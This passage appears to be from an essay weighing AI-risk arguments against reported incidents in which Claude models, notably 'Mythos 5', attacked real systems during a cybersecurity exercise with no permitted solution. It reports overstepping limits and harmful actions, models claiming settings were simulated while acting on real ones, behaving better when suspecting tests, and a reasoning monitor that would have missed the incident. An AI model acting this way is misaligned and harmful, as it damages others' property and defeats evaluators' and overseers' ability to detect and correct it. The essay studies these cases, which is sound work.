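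Anthropic found no sign that any of the models had goals beyond the assigned task, coordinated with other agents, or tried to hide what they had done. METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems, has agreed to investigate the incidents separately.

The incidents support what Yudkowsky and Soares argue about scope. A system that keeps working through setbacks may treat other people's property as one more route to its target, even without any ambition of its own. The incidents also support Gillen against MacDermott, who thought that an AI might know how to hack without seeing any reason to. But the instructions had told these models to attack something, so they were closer to attacking the wrong target than a model studying proteins would be. Nothing in the assessment resembles the later stages of Yudkowsky and Soares's argument, in which a system gathers power for future use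 or resists its operators. Thorstad's distinction between pursuing a useful means and pursuing it catastrophically fits these cases well.

In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the later models Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The exercise had no solution within its permitted limits, so a mild system would have reported failure and stopped. A rate of 30% is still high for a system that companies run in many copies. At that rate, there would be about a 97% chance of at least one severely harmful action in ten independent runs.

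The company couldn't trace the biased reasoning to a single cause, but it found that adding more alignment exercises to training reduced the bias. This is some evidence against the prediction that training can produce only superficial restraint. The evidence is limited because the improvement shows up in tests, and Yudkowsky and Soares expect superficial restraint to pass tests and fail later.

### When the subject suspects a test

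People who know a hidden camera is running will probably behave better than usual, and Hanson expected the same of emulations that suspected a test. Suppose a model recognizes 95 of 100 tests and behaves perfectly in all of them, but does something harmful in one of the five it believes are real situations. Its testers will record a harm rate of 1%, even though the rate when the model believes the situation is real is 20%. Only five of the 100 tests give them evidence about that second rate.

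The 30% figure may exaggerate what Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 would do to a real company, because in the simulated incidents they took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. Shooting someone in a video game doesn't make a person dangerous. However, Mythos 5 also said that it was in a simulation while it was attacking real systems. A model may therefore mistake a real setting for a simulated one when that belief is convenient.

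Reading a model's reasoning isn't enough to tell whether it acted recklessly. Mythos 5 was more willing to admit that its actions might have done harm when researchers told it that no outside observer would see its answer. The company tested new monitoring software that checks a model's written reasoning for signs of recklessness. The software would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model repeatedly stated that nothing was real, and the software also treated those statements as true.

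Ordinary testing before release had given no warning of behavior this severe. Anthropic had never run a cybersecurity exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality. It has since added one, but testers can only write exercises for situations they have thought of.

Records of what models did when nobody was testing for restraint avoid part of the problem. After finding the fourth incident, the company searched about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many kinds of evaluation. Software first picked out 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found no other case as serious as the four. This suggests that such harm has been rare, but it is much weaker evidence of what the models would do if they had the opportunity, because few of those transcripts can have combined an open connection,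 a task with no permitted solution and a target worth attacking.
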